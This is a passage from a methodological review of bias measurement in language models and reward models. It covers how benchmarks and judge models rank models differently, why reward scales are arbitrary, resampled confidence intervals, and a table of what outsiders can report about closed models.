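The measures ranked the models differently. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on positivity. For gender, Flan-T5 XL, an older model, came first of the five with the judge and last on positivity.

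Part of the disagreement arises because the methods reward different answers. In one BBQ question, a British friend was rude to guests at a party, and the expected answer to "Who is a rude guest?" is the British friend. Llama declined to answer and lost the point. The judge's ratings also have quirks. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan replied that they are competitive, while Llama gave a longer answer about historical and cultural factors. The judge, which was also one of the five ranked models, rated Flan's answer as less biased.

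Some of the swaps may be noise, because Berrayana and colleagues rank only five models and give neither confidence intervals nor a numerical measure of agreement between the rankings. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends confidence intervals for the ranks, which would help here. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that more test questions would not remove an error that comes from the judge. A report should therefore name the judge and check the ranking with another one. Rankings avoid the problem of an arbitrary scale, but they still depend on the method as well as the models.

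### Reward models and their arbitrary scales

The scale problem is most extreme in reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train chat models to produce higher-scoring ones. Only the order of the scores matters for choosing the better answer, and every reward model has its own scale.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared the rewards that models gave to sentences about 60 occupations when only the pronoun's gender changed. The average size of the gap was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. These figures don't show that Eurus is 13,000 times as biased, because multiplying all of a model's rewards by 1,000 would multiply its gap by 1,000 without changing its preferences. Similarly, adding dimensions to a word embedding shrinks its direct bias without necessarily changing the stereotypes.

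To compare models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore count how often the female version wins and take the log of the odds. The result is 0.60 for Eurus, which means the female version won about 65 per cent of the time, and 0.03 for ArmoRM, or about 51 per cent. These figures are comparable across models, but they count a tiny preference as much as a strong one.

Their intervals come closest to what Mirzaev and colleagues asked for. To see how much the average gap depends on the choice of occupations, they resampled the 60 occupations 10,000 times. For Skywork-8B, the average gap was −0.873, in favour of male versions, with an interval from −1.28 to −0.51, so a few unusual occupations are unlikely to explain it. For the log odds, they resampled individual sentence pairs instead. Each occupation supplies several pairs, so those intervals may be too narrow.

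The intervals do not account for variation from the prompt or the choice of test, both of which can change the result. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence moved Skywork's log odds from −1.01 to −0.44. ArmoRM looked nearly neutral on pronouns but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely. Totals can mislead here too. Skywork's overall StereoSet result was close to zero because its preference for stereotypes about gender and professions offset its preference against those about race and religion.

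### What carries over from the 2019 proposal

The request for a confidence interval under term sampling applies to language models almost unchanged, except that test items and prompts are sampled instead of words. The request for training settings applies in principle, but people outside the company that trained a closed model usually cannot report them. The table also lists details to report that were not needed for word vectors.

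| Item | Origin | Can an outsider report it for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and settings | 2019 | Only what the developer discloses |
| Spread across training seeds | Experiments on embeddings and language models | No |
| All test items, with a score for each | Adapted from word lists | Yes |
| Interval over test items and prompts | Adapted from term sampling | Yes |
| Exact model version and date of testing | New | Yes, if the provider identifies the version |
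| Full prompts, including the order of options and any neutral option | New | Yes, except for hidden instructions added by the provider |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature and reasoning mode, and the number of repeated calls | New | Mostly |
| Rules for refusals and unclear answers, and the name of any judge model | New | Yes |

Gan and colleagues likewise say that reports should include the task, perspective, role, tone and wording. The STREAM standard's rule on reporting alternative test conditions would work well for these scores.

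Closed models also limit the choice of metric. Gan and colleagues could compute sentence probabilities for only two of their eight models, because the companies behind the closed models do not provide equivalent figures. The original version of CrowS-Pairs therefore cannot be run on closed models, and making a model choose between the two sentences in each pair is a different test.

Missing training settings do less harm when the claim is only about the model. Mirzaev and colleagues wanted the settings reported because researchers were using scores from word vectors to measure bias in the underlying text. Someone deciding whether to use a particular chatbot wants to know how that version behaves, and can find out without knowing how the company trained it. The settings are essential when the claim is about causes, for example that a new data filter made a model less biased. Testing that claim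 requires training with and without the filter, using several seeds for each, and only the developer can do this for a closed model.
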